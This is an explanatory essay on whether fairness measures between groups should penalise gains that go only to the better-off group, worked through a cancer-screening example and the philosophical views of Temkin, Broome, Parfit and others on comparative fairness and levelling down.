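# Should a fairness measure penalise a decision that is already much better for one group?

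## The question, the terms and a worked example

A fairness measure is a rule that scores or ranks decisions by how fair they are between groups, such as men and women or Black and white patients. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of them, mostly for software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical scan, but the same arithmetic works for decisions made by people. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) observed in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* that virtually all existing formulations of fairness aimed to make some benefit equal across individuals or social groups.

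When a decision already serves one group much better than another, improving it only for the better-served group widens the gap without making anyone worse off. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that the wider gap makes the decision less fair. Others hold that a decision cannot become less fair if nobody is worse off.

### Four decisions

A hospital uses a system to screen for cancer in two groups of equal size, A and B. The system finds 80% of the cancers in group A and 60% of those in group B. We call this situation *Start* and write it (80, 60). The hospital is considering three changes. *Raise A only* would raise A to 95% and leave B at 60%. *Raise both* would raise A to 95% and B to 65%. *Cut A* would lower A to 60%, for instance by having the software ignore some of the evidence about A's patients, and leave B at 60%.

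The simplest way to score these for fairness is to subtract one percentage from the other, so that 0 is the best score.

| Decision | Group A | Group B | Gap | Who gains or loses, compared with Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 60 | 20 | |
| Raise A only | 95 | 60 | 35 | A gains 15 |
| Raise both | 95 | 65 | 30 | A gains 15, B gains 5 |
| Cut A | 60 | 60 | 0 | A loses 20 |

Ranking by the gap puts Cut A first, then Start, then Raise both, and Raise A only last. Raise both and Raise A only score worse than leaving the system alone, even though they harm nobody, and Cut A gets a perfect score without benefiting anyone. If 100 people in each group have cancer, the system under Cut A misses 20 people in group A whom it would have caught before and finds no more people in group B.

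The four can also be ordered by whether any group does worse. Going from Cut A to Start, then to Raise A only, then to Raise both, one group gains at each step and no group loses. The gaps along that path are 0, 20, 35 and 30. This ordering therefore conflicts with the ordering by gap on the first two steps, where only group A gains, and agrees with it on the third, where only group B gains. Everyone in this dispute can accept that Raise both is at least as fair as Raise A only. The disagreement is about gains that go entirely or mostly to the group already ahead.

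The example assumes that the improvement comes from a better test, that false alarms stay as they were, and that group A's gain uses up nothing that group B would otherwise have had. In practice, a hospital can often find more cancers by flagging more people, but then more healthy patients go through scans they did not need. Without these assumptions, somebody might well be worse off under Raise A only, and the two sides could agree that it was unfair for that reason.

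### The basic terms

An outcome level is how well a decision serves a group on a chosen scale, which here is the share of the group's cancers that the system finds. A gap measure is a fairness measure that depends only on the difference or ratio between the groups' outcome levels. Anyone who uses one needs only the column of gaps in the table, not the four pairs of numbers. For example, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, imagine a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. They define one algorithm as more fair than another if the absolute difference between the two groups' error rates is smaller.

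Three group fairness measures come up most often, and they differ in the scale on which they compare the groups.

- Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group receive the decision in question, such as a loan or a call for a follow-up scan.
- Equal detection rates, or equal opportunity, requires that among the people who really have the condition (or really would repay the loan), the system correctly identify the same share in each group.
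- Equal error rates, or equalised odds, requires that both the share of real cases the system misses and the share of people it wrongly flags be the same in each group.

The second and third criteria need a record of who actually had the condition. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that people use equal selection rates when no such record exists. Each of the three criteria becomes a gap measure when it is reported as the difference between groups. The screening example uses the second.

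People can disagree about which scale to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the current literature to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The program did well on another measure, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no program can equalise both figures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Both sides assumed that fairness required some number to be equal for the two groups, but they disagreed about which one. The question about Raise A arises only once everybody has agreed on a scale and the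 groups' levels on it differ.

The opposing idea relies on a term from economics, Pareto dominance. One decision Pareto-dominates another if no group does worse under it and at least one does better. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines this for machine learning in terms of risk, where lower is better, so no group's risk may be higher and at least one group's must be lower. A fairness measure satisfies the Pareto condition if it never ranks the dominating decision as less fair. Any measure that gives a better score to a smaller gap breaks the condition, for example when comparing Start with Raise A only.

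A measure can satisfy the Pareto condition and still score Raise A only and Start as equally fair. Heidari and colleagues adopt a rule that is stricter in this respect, monotonicity, which requires the score to go up if everyone is better off. The Pareto condition also doesn't restrict how a measure ranks two decisions when one group does better under the first and the other does better under the second. For example, moving from Start to a decision at (70, 70) would lower group A by ten points and raise group B by ten, so a measure can rank the two decisions either way.

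The condition also differs from a ban on harm. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests bias-mitigation methods against a "no-harm" criterion, which requires that no group's risk be higher than under the original model. This criterion restricts what a developer may do to make a model fairer. With Start as the original, it rules out Cut A and allows the rest, but it doesn't determine whether Raise A only is more or less fair than Start.

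Levelling down is reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the worse-off group, as in Cut A. Raising up is improving the outcome of the already better-off group while the other group's outcome stays the same, as in Raise A only. Raise both is neither. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe levelling down with a similar case, a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer first relabels some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk. This catches more of their cancers but also causes more false alarms, and the developer stops when further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, so that the system misses more of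 their cancers too. This second step is levelling down, because it harms white patients without helping Black patients.

### What each side finds wrong with the other's measure

A gap measure gives its best score only to equal outcomes, even when one group's outcome is already very good. A system at (99, 95) has a gap of 4 and a system at (60, 60) has a gap of 0, so the measure rates the second as fairer, although that system misses far more cancers in both groups. Outcomes can also be equal at any level. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a classifier achieves equal selection rates if it gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group, whether that share is everybody, nobody or anything in between.

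Heidari and colleagues compare invented models that give benefits to five people. One gives each person a benefit of 0.8 and another gives each person 1. A measure of inequality alone rates these two equally, although everyone does better under the second. A third model gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The same measure ranks it below the first model, though four people gain and the fifth loses only 0.02.

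The fault can also occur on scales where a lower number is better. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) measures how much each group has to complain about in ranking systems. A penalty on the absolute gap between groups rewards an increase in complaints from the group that had fewer, if that narrows the gap.

The opposite complaint is that the Pareto condition permits too much. Under any measure that satisfies it, a further gain to the leading group cannot lower fairness, however far ahead that group already is. If detection rates move from (80, 60) to (95, 60) and then to (100, 60), neither step can lower the fairness score, and the same would be true if group B had been at 10 all along. Detection rates cannot exceed 100, but on a scale with no ceiling, such as income, the leading group's advantage could grow without limit and the score would never have to fall.

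People who object to a measure that lets group A's lead over group B grow without penalty usually have particular groups in mind. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that discrimination is wrong because it systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage relative to others. They suggest that a single employer who rejects left-handed applicants is being arbitrary, but that handedness would become a matter of special concern, as race and gender are, if it began to decide people's chances in every part of life. On that view, how far B trails A is worth tracking, and such a measure fails to track it.

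### Less fair, worse overall, and what to do

There are three separate questions: whether Raise A is less fair than Start, whether it is worse overall, and whether the hospital should reject it, or undo it if it has already gone ahead. People often treat an argument about one as if it settled the others.

Fairness is one respect in which decisions can be better or worse. Some of the disagreement is about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the complaint that a person did worse than others from the complaint that they did worse than they ought to have done, and notes that some writers call the first a matter of "fairness" and the second a matter of "justice". Another question is what a gap between groups is evidence of. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that fairness requires the predicted event to be equally frequent among people with the same risk score, whichever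 group they belong to. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the balance of errors only as a sign that something may be unfair.

Whether a decision is worse overall also depends on everything else that matters about it, including how many cancers the system finds. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Temkin compares a population in which some people are at level 2000 and others at 1000 with one in which some are at 20 and others at 10. Many would call the first better, all things considered, even though it is more unequal. Temkin also accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is, but denies that it would be better to blind everyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

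Some egalitarians respond to the case of levelling down by saying that it always makes the outcome worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) calls this reply mistaken, because we must still ask whether levelling down makes things better *in one way*.

Judging whether a decision is fair doesn't settle what to do. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that if you can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but you should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness. The alternatives also matter. If the money for Raise A only would also pay for Raise both, somebody who sees nothing unfair in group A's gain may still want the hospital to choose Raise both. A gap can also be a reason to investigate a system without being a reason to change it. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard gap measures as a helpful warning that an algorithm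 may be harming groups in different ways, but see a danger in using them to choose which model to deploy.

Several positions on Raise A only are possible once the questions are separated. One can call it less fair than Start but better overall, and keep the improvement. One can deny that it is less fair, since nobody has lost anything, in which case fairness gives no reason against it. A strict egalitarian, who values only equality, must call it both less fair and worse, and must prefer Cut A to every other option in the table. One can also see nothing wrong with group A's gain but insist that 60% is too low for group B and that the hospital should focus on that group next.

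## The case for calling the decision less fair

Someone can argue that Raise A only is less fair than Start, even if it harms nobody, because fairness depends on how group B fares relative to group A. B falls further behind when A moves from 80 to 95. Philosophers call this comparative fairness, which concerns how one party fares or is treated relative to another. Larry Temkin and John Broome have both developed versions of it. Temkin's is about how well off people are, and Broome's is about what we owe them.

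### Equality as comparative fairness

Temkin (2014), in *Illuminating Egalitarianism*, imagines giving one sweet to Andrea and two to Rebecca, and predicts that Andrea will protest that this is unfair. Nobody has taken anything from Andrea, and one sweet is better than none, so her complaint must be about Rebecca's two. Temkin thinks our concern for equality is the part of our concern for fairness that deals with how people fare relative to others. On his view, inequality is bad when and because it is unfair, and it is unfair when one person is worse off than another who is no more deserving.

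Temkin objects to bad luck only where it leaves equally deserving people unequally well off. Suppose John, a criminal, escapes capture, but then a falling branch injures him and leaves him worse off than law-abiding Mary. John didn't cause the branch to fall, yet Temkin sees no unfairness here, because John deserves less than Mary. But if someone is hurt while rescuing a drowning child, it may be unfair that she ends up worse off than other people, even though she chose to attempt the rescue.

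Patients in group B have presumably done nothing to deserve a worse chance of having their cancers found, so on Temkin's account the gap at Start is unfair and Raise A makes it worse. But Temkin cares about inequality in what matters most to people's lives, such as their welfare or opportunities, and a detection rate is only one part of that. If group A were much poorer than group B and died much younger, raising its detection rate could make the two groups more equal overall, and Temkin would then have a reason of fairness to welcome it. The argument is strongest when the group that leads on the chosen scale isn't worse off in other ways.

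Critics often suspect that this kind of complaint is just envy. The philosopher Roger Crisp has speculated that concern for comparative fairness begins as envy, which sympathy then extends to other people's cases. Temkin (2003) answers in *Egalitarianism Defended* that many people who object to inequality have nothing to envy. Some feel guilty about their own good fortune. Others condemn the inequality between a clan leader of the past and his followers, although they know that they live far better than the leader did. Temkin also points out that sympathy only leads us to share a complaint that we find reasonable, so we wouldn't come to regard somebody's situation as unfair if we thought they were merely envious.

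Another example involves Temkin's two daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have excellent lives, but Andrea, by pure luck, is slightly better off in every way. She even finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, while Becky never finds one and isn't envious. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would hide it under his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. The example supports giving a benefit to the person who is behind. But the choice between Raise A only and Start is between benefiting the person ahead and benefiting nobody, and the example doesn't quite support calling a decision less fair in that case.

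Two of Temkin's other cases do have that structure. In one, some people stumble on rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else still dies. A child who must die asks why her friend Katie doesn't have to, and says it isn't fair. Temkin agrees, even though the berries made nothing worse for her, and thinks it would be unfair even if she never learned about Katie. The other case comes from Crisp, who asks us to choose between giving fine wine to ten rich people, raising their welfare from 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92. Crisp would give it to the super-rich. Temkin would rather neither group got it, because some people struggle to survive through no fault of their own, and more luxuries for the rich make that unfairness worse. He thinks this would be true even if nobody could redirect the money to the needy.

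How much these cases prove depends on whether readers share Temkin's reactions for the right reason. The berries case is fairly free of distractions. In the wine case, it is hard to ignore that the money could have saved lives, even though Temkin tells us to. He makes a similar criticism of Crisp, suggesting that readers may forget that the rich in Crisp's example are worse off than the super-rich. Temkin says that his examples illuminate the egalitarian view but don't prove it. Opponents can still insist that nothing is worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody.

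### Broome's theory of claims

Broome's theory is about how to share out a good when several people have some call on it. He distinguishes three kinds of reason, which Wu (2022) illustrates in *Fairness as comparative desert*. Suppose you win a laptop and could give it to your son, who would play games on it, or to your daughter, who is learning to program and could write a game that her brother would enjoy too. Giving it to her does more good, which is a reason of benefit. Next, suppose you and a companion are lost in a desert and you own the last bottle of water. Your companion may not snatch it, however useful it would be to them. Philosophers call this a side-constraint, because it settles directly what people may not do. Finally, suppose a child of seven and a teenager of eighteen survive a shipwreck with one life-preserver between them. The child needs it more and so has a claim to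 it.

A claim, in Broome's sense, is a duty owed to a particular person to give them a good, rather than a general reason to do good. Unlike a side-constraint, it doesn't settle the matter by itself. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as sources of claims, but doesn't give a full list. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, notes that not every need creates a claim. Someone who needs an onion to cook dinner might have a claim on a neighbour they have helped before, but hardly on anybody else.

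To examine how claims count when we can't satisfy them all, Broome imagines that someone must go on a mission that will probably kill them. The candidates are alike, except that one has talents that would make the mission more likely to succeed, but no more likely that she would survive. Everyone has an equal claim to stay behind. If we simply weighed all the reasons, we would send the talented candidate, because the equal claims cancel out and her better chance of success decides the matter. Giving claims more weight wouldn't change this, since everyone's claim would gain the same weight. Broome thinks sending her on this basis would be unfair to her, although it could still be right if the mission were important enough. So claims must count in some way other than by being weighed, and Broome proposes that equal claims call for equal satisfaction.

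Stronger claims call for more satisfaction than weaker ones, but the weaker ones still call for some: they "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones". Broome concludes that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. As Piller says, this isn't the only way to extend the rule about equal claims. One could say instead that whenever claims differ, whoever has the strongest claim gets everything. But then, if two people earned a reward together and one did slightly more of the work, that person would get the whole reward.

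Broome's main argument for the theory is that it explains why lotteries can be fair. Suppose two people have equal claims to a medicine that can't be divided. Giving it to one of them without a lottery treats them unequally in every way. Drawing lots gives them equal chances, though only one gets the medicine. Giving it to neither treats them equally in every way. A lottery is therefore fairer than picking someone, but less fair than giving the medicine to neither.

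This last result follows from Broome's view that fairness is strictly comparative. Piller compares this to saying that two people are equally rich, which we can't check by looking at one person's bank account. In the same way, we can't tell whether someone has been treated fairly until we know how others with claims have fared. Giving everybody more of what they have a claim to would be better, but in Broome's view it wouldn't be fairer.

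### A debt that Romeo cannot repay

Wintein and Heilmann (2024) illustrate the theory with a simple case in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio, but has only 40 left. Their claims are equally strong because Romeo made a promise to each of them, even though Benvolio's claim is three times as large. Satisfying the claims equally means repaying the same percentage of each debt.

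| Abram gets | Benvolio gets | Share of Abram's debt | Share of Benvolio's debt | Romeo keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 25% | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 25% | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 100% | 25% | 5 |

On Broome's theory, any payment in which Benvolio gets three times as much as Abram is perfectly fair, although the first row is the obvious answer. Paying nobody is also perfectly fair, since each creditor then recovers the same share of his debt. Broome accepts this, writing that people with equal claims have had fair treatment if they get equal amounts, even if the amount is "small or none at all". Romeo's reasons to pay out as much as possible come from parts of morality other than fairness.

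The last two rows have the same structure as the hospital's choice. In the fourth, Romeo already treats Abram better than Benvolio. In the fifth, Romeo gives Abram ten more, which Romeo would otherwise have kept, so Abram recovers everything and Benvolio still recovers a quarter. Benvolio has lost nothing, but he now has a stronger reason to complain, because Romeo has kept his whole promise to Abram and only a quarter of the same promise to Benvolio.

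### Claims and the four decisions

In the hospital case, suppose that people with cancer have a claim to have it found, leaving aside for now whether a group as such can hold a claim. If claims in A and B are equally strong, fairness requires equal detection rates, and Cut A is the only one of the four decisions that achieves them. Under Raise A only, the ratio of A's rate to B's rises from 1.33 to 1.58, which is further from equality.

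Calling the decision *less* fair also requires assuming that a larger departure from proportion is more unfair. Broome's formula identifies the perfectly fair distributions but doesn't rank the others, and Wintein and Heilmann also decline to define a measure that would. Piller does compare degrees of unfairness, for instance when he says that neglecting a stronger claim is worse than neglecting a weaker one, but he leaves these comparisons to judgement. If a larger departure is more unfair, then a decision that benefits only the leading group is less fair by either the difference or the ratio between the groups, because both grow.

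The verdict can change if A's claim is stronger, perhaps because cancers in group A grow faster and a missed one does more harm. One simple way to account for this is to divide A's detection rate by the strength of its claim relative to B's, then subtract B's rate. The result is zero when the two rates are in proportion to the claims, positive when A gets more than its proportional share, and negative when it gets less.

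| Decision | Equal claims | A's claim one third stronger | A's claim twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (80, 60) | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Raise A only (95, 60) | 35 | 11.25 | −12.5 |
| Raise both (95, 65) | 30 | 6.25 | −17.5 |
| Cut A (60, 60) | 0 | −15 | −30 |

If A's claim is one third stronger, Start is perfectly fair and Raise A only is less fair, as before, but Cut A is now the least fair of the four because it gives equal rates to groups with unequal claims. If A's claim is twice as strong, Raise A only comes closest to proportion. It is fairer even than Raise both, which gives B five more points when B already has more than its share. So on this way of applying Broome's theory, raising only the leading group's rate makes a decision less fair if that group already has at least its proportional share, or if the increase takes it further above that share than it was below it. A gap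 measure ignores the strength of claims, so it will agree with the theory only when the claims are equal.

Claim strengths are hard to measure, and Piller reports an objection by Kirkpatrick and Eastwood that the right weights are often almost impossible to work out. He replies that this depends on the case. If one person put nine hours into a shared task and another put in one, the weights are obvious. For the loss of an arm against the loss of a finger, Piller would only say that the stronger claim deserves between 75% and 98% of the total weight. Ranges that wide would be too coarse for the hospital. A claim one third stronger than B's has about 57% of the total weight and a claim twice as strong has about 67%, so a single range could cover both, although they lead to opposite verdicts on Raise A only.

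Even if patients have equal claims, Cut A also falls short of perfect fairness among individuals on Broome's theory. Its 60% detection rate in both groups gives patients equal chances, as a lottery would, but the system still finds some people's cancers and misses others'. Only a system that finds every cancer or none would be perfectly fair among individual patients.

Broome also has a more direct reply to the objection that nobody is worse off under Raise A only. He thinks that "unfairness is bad for a person, whatever she may feel about it", so if the decision is unfair to patients in B, it harms them. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, finds this implausible. He asks us to choose, purely out of self-interest, between two similar lives, one of which has slightly more pleasure, friendship and achievement but also a small unfairness. He thinks this life is clearly better for the person living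 it. A defender of Broome could reply that the unfairness is a harm, but one too small to outweigh the other goods. Broome's argument can't establish that Raise A only is unfair, because the harm exists only if it is, but it does mean that opponents can't assume that nobody is worse off.

### Whether fairness is only comparative

Hooker mainly objects to the idea that paying nobody can be fair. Suppose you have promised Jack and Jill £50 each and have enough to pay both, but burn the money instead. On Broome's theory you have treated them fairly, because you have treated them equally. Hooker thinks you have been unfair to each of them, whatever you did to the other. He calls the kind of fairness you have violated individual or absolute fairness. It is the same as non-comparative fairness, which depends on whether each party gets what it is owed, whatever others get. He concludes that fairness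 requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims".

Other philosophers have taken the same side. Wintein and Heilmann report that Saunders calls it unfair to keep or burn money that could have gone towards a debt, that Lazenby raises the issue in passing, and that Curtis also gives fairness a non-comparative part. If they are right, Raise A only is less fair in one way but fairer in another, because more people in A get what the hospital owes them.

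Piller defends Broome by separating two requirements: we should satisfy people's claims, and we should satisfy them proportionally. Only the second is a matter of fairness, so Broome can agree that burning the money is wrong. Piller tests this on a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. The students can rightly complain, but perhaps of injustice rather than unfairness, since the lecturer treats them all alike. Piller also cites the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was beaten by police at a protest in 1968 and reportedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police beat everyone.

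Piller admits that in ordinary speech we could just as well call the dice-throwing unfair, but he argues that we need a purely comparative idea whatever we call it. If the lecturer made an exception and marked one essay properly, and the mark was poor, its author could ask why he hadn't had his chance with the dice. Hooker keeps proportionality, so adding a non-comparative part doesn't by itself remove group B's complaint. For Raise A only, what matters is how the two parts combine.

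Wintein and Heilmann make an exact proposal that favours the other side. They distinguish absolute claims, which should be met in full whatever claims others have, from notional claims, which entitle someone only to a share that depends on comparison with others' claims. Abram's claim to his 20 is absolute. But if Anna works one day a week on a project, Beta works three, and the project turns out to be worth 20, Anna has a notional claim to part of the 20, and nothing has gone wrong if she gets 5. They argue that fairness requires satisfying absolute claims as far as possible without giving anyone more than they have a claim to, and satisfying individual claims in proportion to their strength. When the two requirements conflict, absolute claims take priority.

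Wintein and Heilmann motivate this priority with a case in which Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio and has the full 80, but Abram's greater need makes his claim twice as strong. Strict proportion requires that Abram recover twice as large a share of what he is owed as Benvolio. Romeo could do that by paying Abram in full, paying Benvolio only 30 and keeping the rest. Wintein and Heilmann think this absurd, since "fairness should not demand to level down". When there isn't enough for everyone, their rule first divides the money in proportion to the size of each debt times the strength of the claim. If that would give anyone more than they are owed, the rule gives them exactly what they are owed and divides the remainder among the others. For example, if Romeo also owes 40 to Capulet and still has 80, proportional division would give Abram 22.86. The rule gives him 20 and splits the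 other 60 between Benvolio and Capulet, who get 36 and 24, or 60% of what they are owed.

They also say that one distribution satisfies individual claims to a greater extent than another if nobody gets less satisfaction and somebody gets more. This is the Pareto comparison from the worked example, applied to claims. So if patients have absolute claims to have their cancers found, Raise A only does better than Start on the requirement that takes priority. Raise both does better still, and fairness requires it if the hospital can choose any of the four. If patients have only notional claims, say to a share of a limited screening budget, proportion is the only requirement left, and it counts against Raise A only. The dispute then depends on what the hospital owes its patients. A doctor who misses a cancer seems to fail the patient regardless of how other patients fare, which suggests that at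 least some of these claims are absolute.

Wu resists the move to absolute fairness by treating fairness as comparative desert. If you owe money to Gertrude and Harold and repay neither in full, Gertrude's complaint rests on your promise to her and has nothing to do with Harold, so Wu doesn't count it as a complaint about fairness. By contrast, suppose the minimum sentence for pickpocketing is three months, but Alex gets one month and Beth gets two. Beth has a comparative complaint, even though her own sentence is lighter than she deserves. If a poor harvest means that two equally skilled basket-weavers each get half the usual grain for their baskets, both get less than they deserve, but Wu sees no unfairness. On this view, patients in B could complain about "Raise A only" even if their own care were as good as they deserved.

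### Objections to proportion and to claims

Hooker also denies that fairness always calls for proportion. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life is a thousand times more important. A proportional lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving the medicine to the first person without a lottery.

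Piller agrees about this case but thinks that Broome's theory can accommodate it. A weighted lottery avoids the unfairness of denying the weaker claimant any chance, but risks the unfairness of the weaker claim winning. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, taking away a 49% chance is seriously unfair and a win for the weaker claim is only slightly unfair, so a lottery is fairer. If the ratio is 90 to 10, the weaker claimant loses little by having no chance, but it would be very unfair if they won, so it is fairer to satisfy the stronger claim directly. This makes the theory more plausible but leaves more to judgement. It also suggests that the hospital's patients in B have little to complain about if A's claim is far stronger than theirs.

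Patrick Tomlin doubts that fairness is about claims in Broome's sense. If fairness is the proportional satisfaction of claims, he argues, nobody could have a claim to fair treatment itself, and treating people unfairly wouldn't wrong them. Nor could fairness help us decide who should have which claims, or how to share out goods that nobody has a claim to. For example, a charity might give the hospital a new test that happens to work only for group A. If nobody had a claim to such a test, Broome's theory doesn't apply, although patients in B may well feel that the result is unfair.

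Wu makes a related point with two cases. If you decide to give two lottery tickets to charity and both go to Oxfam, another charity, Care, can't complain of unfairness, because it had no claim to a ticket. But if a doctor has one pill and two patients with the same disease, and gives it to one of them without tossing a coin, the other can complain. Wu thinks the cases differ because a doctor's role includes a duty to treat patients fairly, and that Broome's theory doesn't explain this difference. On this view, the complaint about Raise A is stronger coming from the hospital's own patients than it would be if a donor had simply chosen to help group A.

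It also matters how much people have a claim to. Wintein, in *To be fair* (2023), argues that claims have both amounts and strengths, and criticises Curtis for recognising only amounts. For example, Abram and Benvolio have equally strong claims to different amounts, while Anna and Beta have claims of different strengths to the same amount. Wintein and Heilmann add that nobody can have more than 100% of a claim satisfied. If Marta has £60 and owes Alice £20 and Bob £10, paying the £30 she owes is all that fairness requires. Wintein and Heilmann accept that she should split any gift on top equally, but only so that neither prefers the other's gift, which they regard as separate from fairness.

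The argument from claims works only if the leading group has a claim to a higher detection rate than it already has. Suppose the hospital owes every group a detection rate of 80% and nothing more. At Start, group A has all of what it is owed, and group B has 60 out of 80, or 75%. Under Raise A only, these figures stay the same, because nobody has a claim to the extra fifteen points, so the decision is no less fair than Start in this respect. Raise both is fairer than Start, since B then has 81% of what it is owed. If patients instead have a claim to the best detection possible, A's gain further satisfies its claim, and Raise A only is less fair than Start.

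### Fairness as one value among several

Broome and Temkin can both call a decision less fair without recommending against it. Broome would save five people over one without tossing a coin, although he thinks that only the toss would be fair. Fairness also doesn't always settle what to do. If Romeo can pay everyone or no one, both options may be equally fair, but he should still pay everyone. Temkin doesn't claim that the immortality berries would make the world worse overall.

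Raise A only would find fifteen more cancers for every hundred in group A. The benefit and the separate demand to satisfy claims both count in its favour. Comparative fairness counts against it if the claims are equal and extend that far. Broome offers no formula for weighing these considerations, and fairness will sometimes outweigh the others. Piller mentions children who would rather cancel a family outing than see a sibling win the right to choose it, and firms that would rather nobody got a public resource than a competitor did. Temkin is inclined to think it better, all things considered, that nobody gets the fine wine. The benefit is much larger with cancers. A comparative theorist can hold that finding them matters more than the added unfairness to group B, and so accept Raise A only.

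## The case against: nobody is worse off

Opponents of the comparative view first point out that "Raise A only" leaves group B exactly as it was. If the decision is less fair, that isn't because of anything that has happened to a patient in B.

Refusing the improvement leaves somebody worse off than they could have been. Arneson (2014) argues that if we can improve a person's situation without making anyone else worse off, it is unfair to that person to do nothing, unless we change things in some other way that leaves nobody with a similar complaint. A patient in group A whose cancer the better test would have caught could make this complaint to a hospital that stayed at Start. Arneson thinks pointing to the gap "is no answer at all" to the complaint, although other considerations might answer it. He also admits this can't show that equality has no value in itself, because anyone who finds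 the hospital's answer empty must already believe it has none.

### Blinding the sighted

The best-known argument that equality has no value in itself is the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, directs it at people who think it bad in itself that some are worse off than others. If they are right, removing an inequality must be in one way a change for the better, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster destroys everything extra that the better-off had. These egalitarians have to welcome the disaster in one respect. Or suppose half a population is blind. They have to say that it would be in one way better if we blinded the sighted, even though this would do nothing for the blind.

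Parfit contrasts this with a case in which people are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think this policy justified, because the blind twins gain their sight. Many people find it impossible to believe that a result is in any way good when nobody gains from it. The hospital's Cut A, like blinding the sighted, makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

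Temkin also answers the mirror image of this objection, the raising-up objection. He describes a change that makes everybody better off, and leaves the worst-off with better lives than the best-off had before, but widens the gap between them. For example, a screening system might go from (50, 40) to (95, 65), which widens the gap from 10 to 30. Objectors ask how such a change could be bad in any way when it is bad for nobody.

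Levelling down is raising up in reverse. Moving from Cut A to Start raises group A from 60 to 80, and moving back lowers it to 60. Anyone who says the first move makes the system less fair must also say the second makes it fairer. So someone who says only that Raise A is less fair than Start can't dismiss the blinding case as irrelevant.

People may still react to the cases differently, for reasons that have little to do with equality. Temkin points out that an egalitarian could say we have no reason to blind somebody, because it is wrong, even if the greater equality would be good. Parfit's natural disaster avoids this complication, since nobody acts wrongly. Raising up avoids it too, since nobody loses anything, and here the objection seems weaker. Many people would sympathise with the child who must die while her friend Katie lives for ever, yet be horrified by the idea of blinding the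 sighted. This suggests that some of the horror is about the harm, and not about the idea that equality has value.

### Never better overall, or better in no respect

Someone who objects to levelling down could be making the weak claim that it never makes things better overall, or the strong claim that it doesn't make things better in any respect. Parfit's objection depends on the strong claim. Hausman (2014) explains that people who value equality need not think levelling down is ever good all things considered, but they must think it is always good in one respect.

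A pluralist egalitarian, who values both equality and people's wellbeing, can accept the weak claim as long as they don't give equality too much weight. As a rough illustration, we can score each of the hospital's decisions by adding the two detection rates and subtracting some weight times the gap between them.

| Decision | Sum of rates | Gap | Overall score, weight 0.5 | Overall score, weight 1.5 |
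|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (80, 60) | 140 | 20 | 130 | 110 |
| Raise A only (95, 60) | 155 | 35 | 137.5 | 102.5 |
| Raise both (95, 65) | 160 | 30 | 145 | 115 |
| Cut A (60, 60) | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

At a weight of 0.5, "Raise A only" beats "Start" because the extra cancers found outweigh the larger gap, and "Cut A" comes last. At a weight of 1.5, "Cut A" comes first and "Raise A only" comes last. Each point that goes to group A alone adds one to the sum and one to the gap, so it raises the overall score if the weight is below 1 and lowers it if the weight is above 1. A pluralist with a weight between 0 and 1 therefore accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one.

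Some pluralists do not accept even the weak claim. Temkin, for example, prefers that neither the rich nor the super-rich get the fine wine, so he judges that a gain for some people can make things worse overall even if it leaves nobody else worse off.

*Inequality, injustice and levelling down* (2008) argues instead that valuing equality doesn't imply that levelling down is an improvement at all. It defends a "common good" principle of equality, which favours situations where everyone is better off over those where everyone is worse off. On this principle, Raise both would be better than Start even though the gap is wider. This doesn't yet settle the case of Raise A only, where half the patients gain nothing.

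Parfit also describes egalitarians to whom the objection does not apply. Telic egalitarians, as he calls them, think that unequal outcomes are bad. Deontic egalitarians think instead that we have a duty to aim for equality in certain situations, such as when we share something out. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a special claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim to have the others brought down. In the hospital's case, group B would have a claim to a rate of 80% at Start and of 95% under Raise A only. Under Raise A only, the hospital would fall further short of what it owes B, but nobody in B would have a claim to have A's improvement undone.

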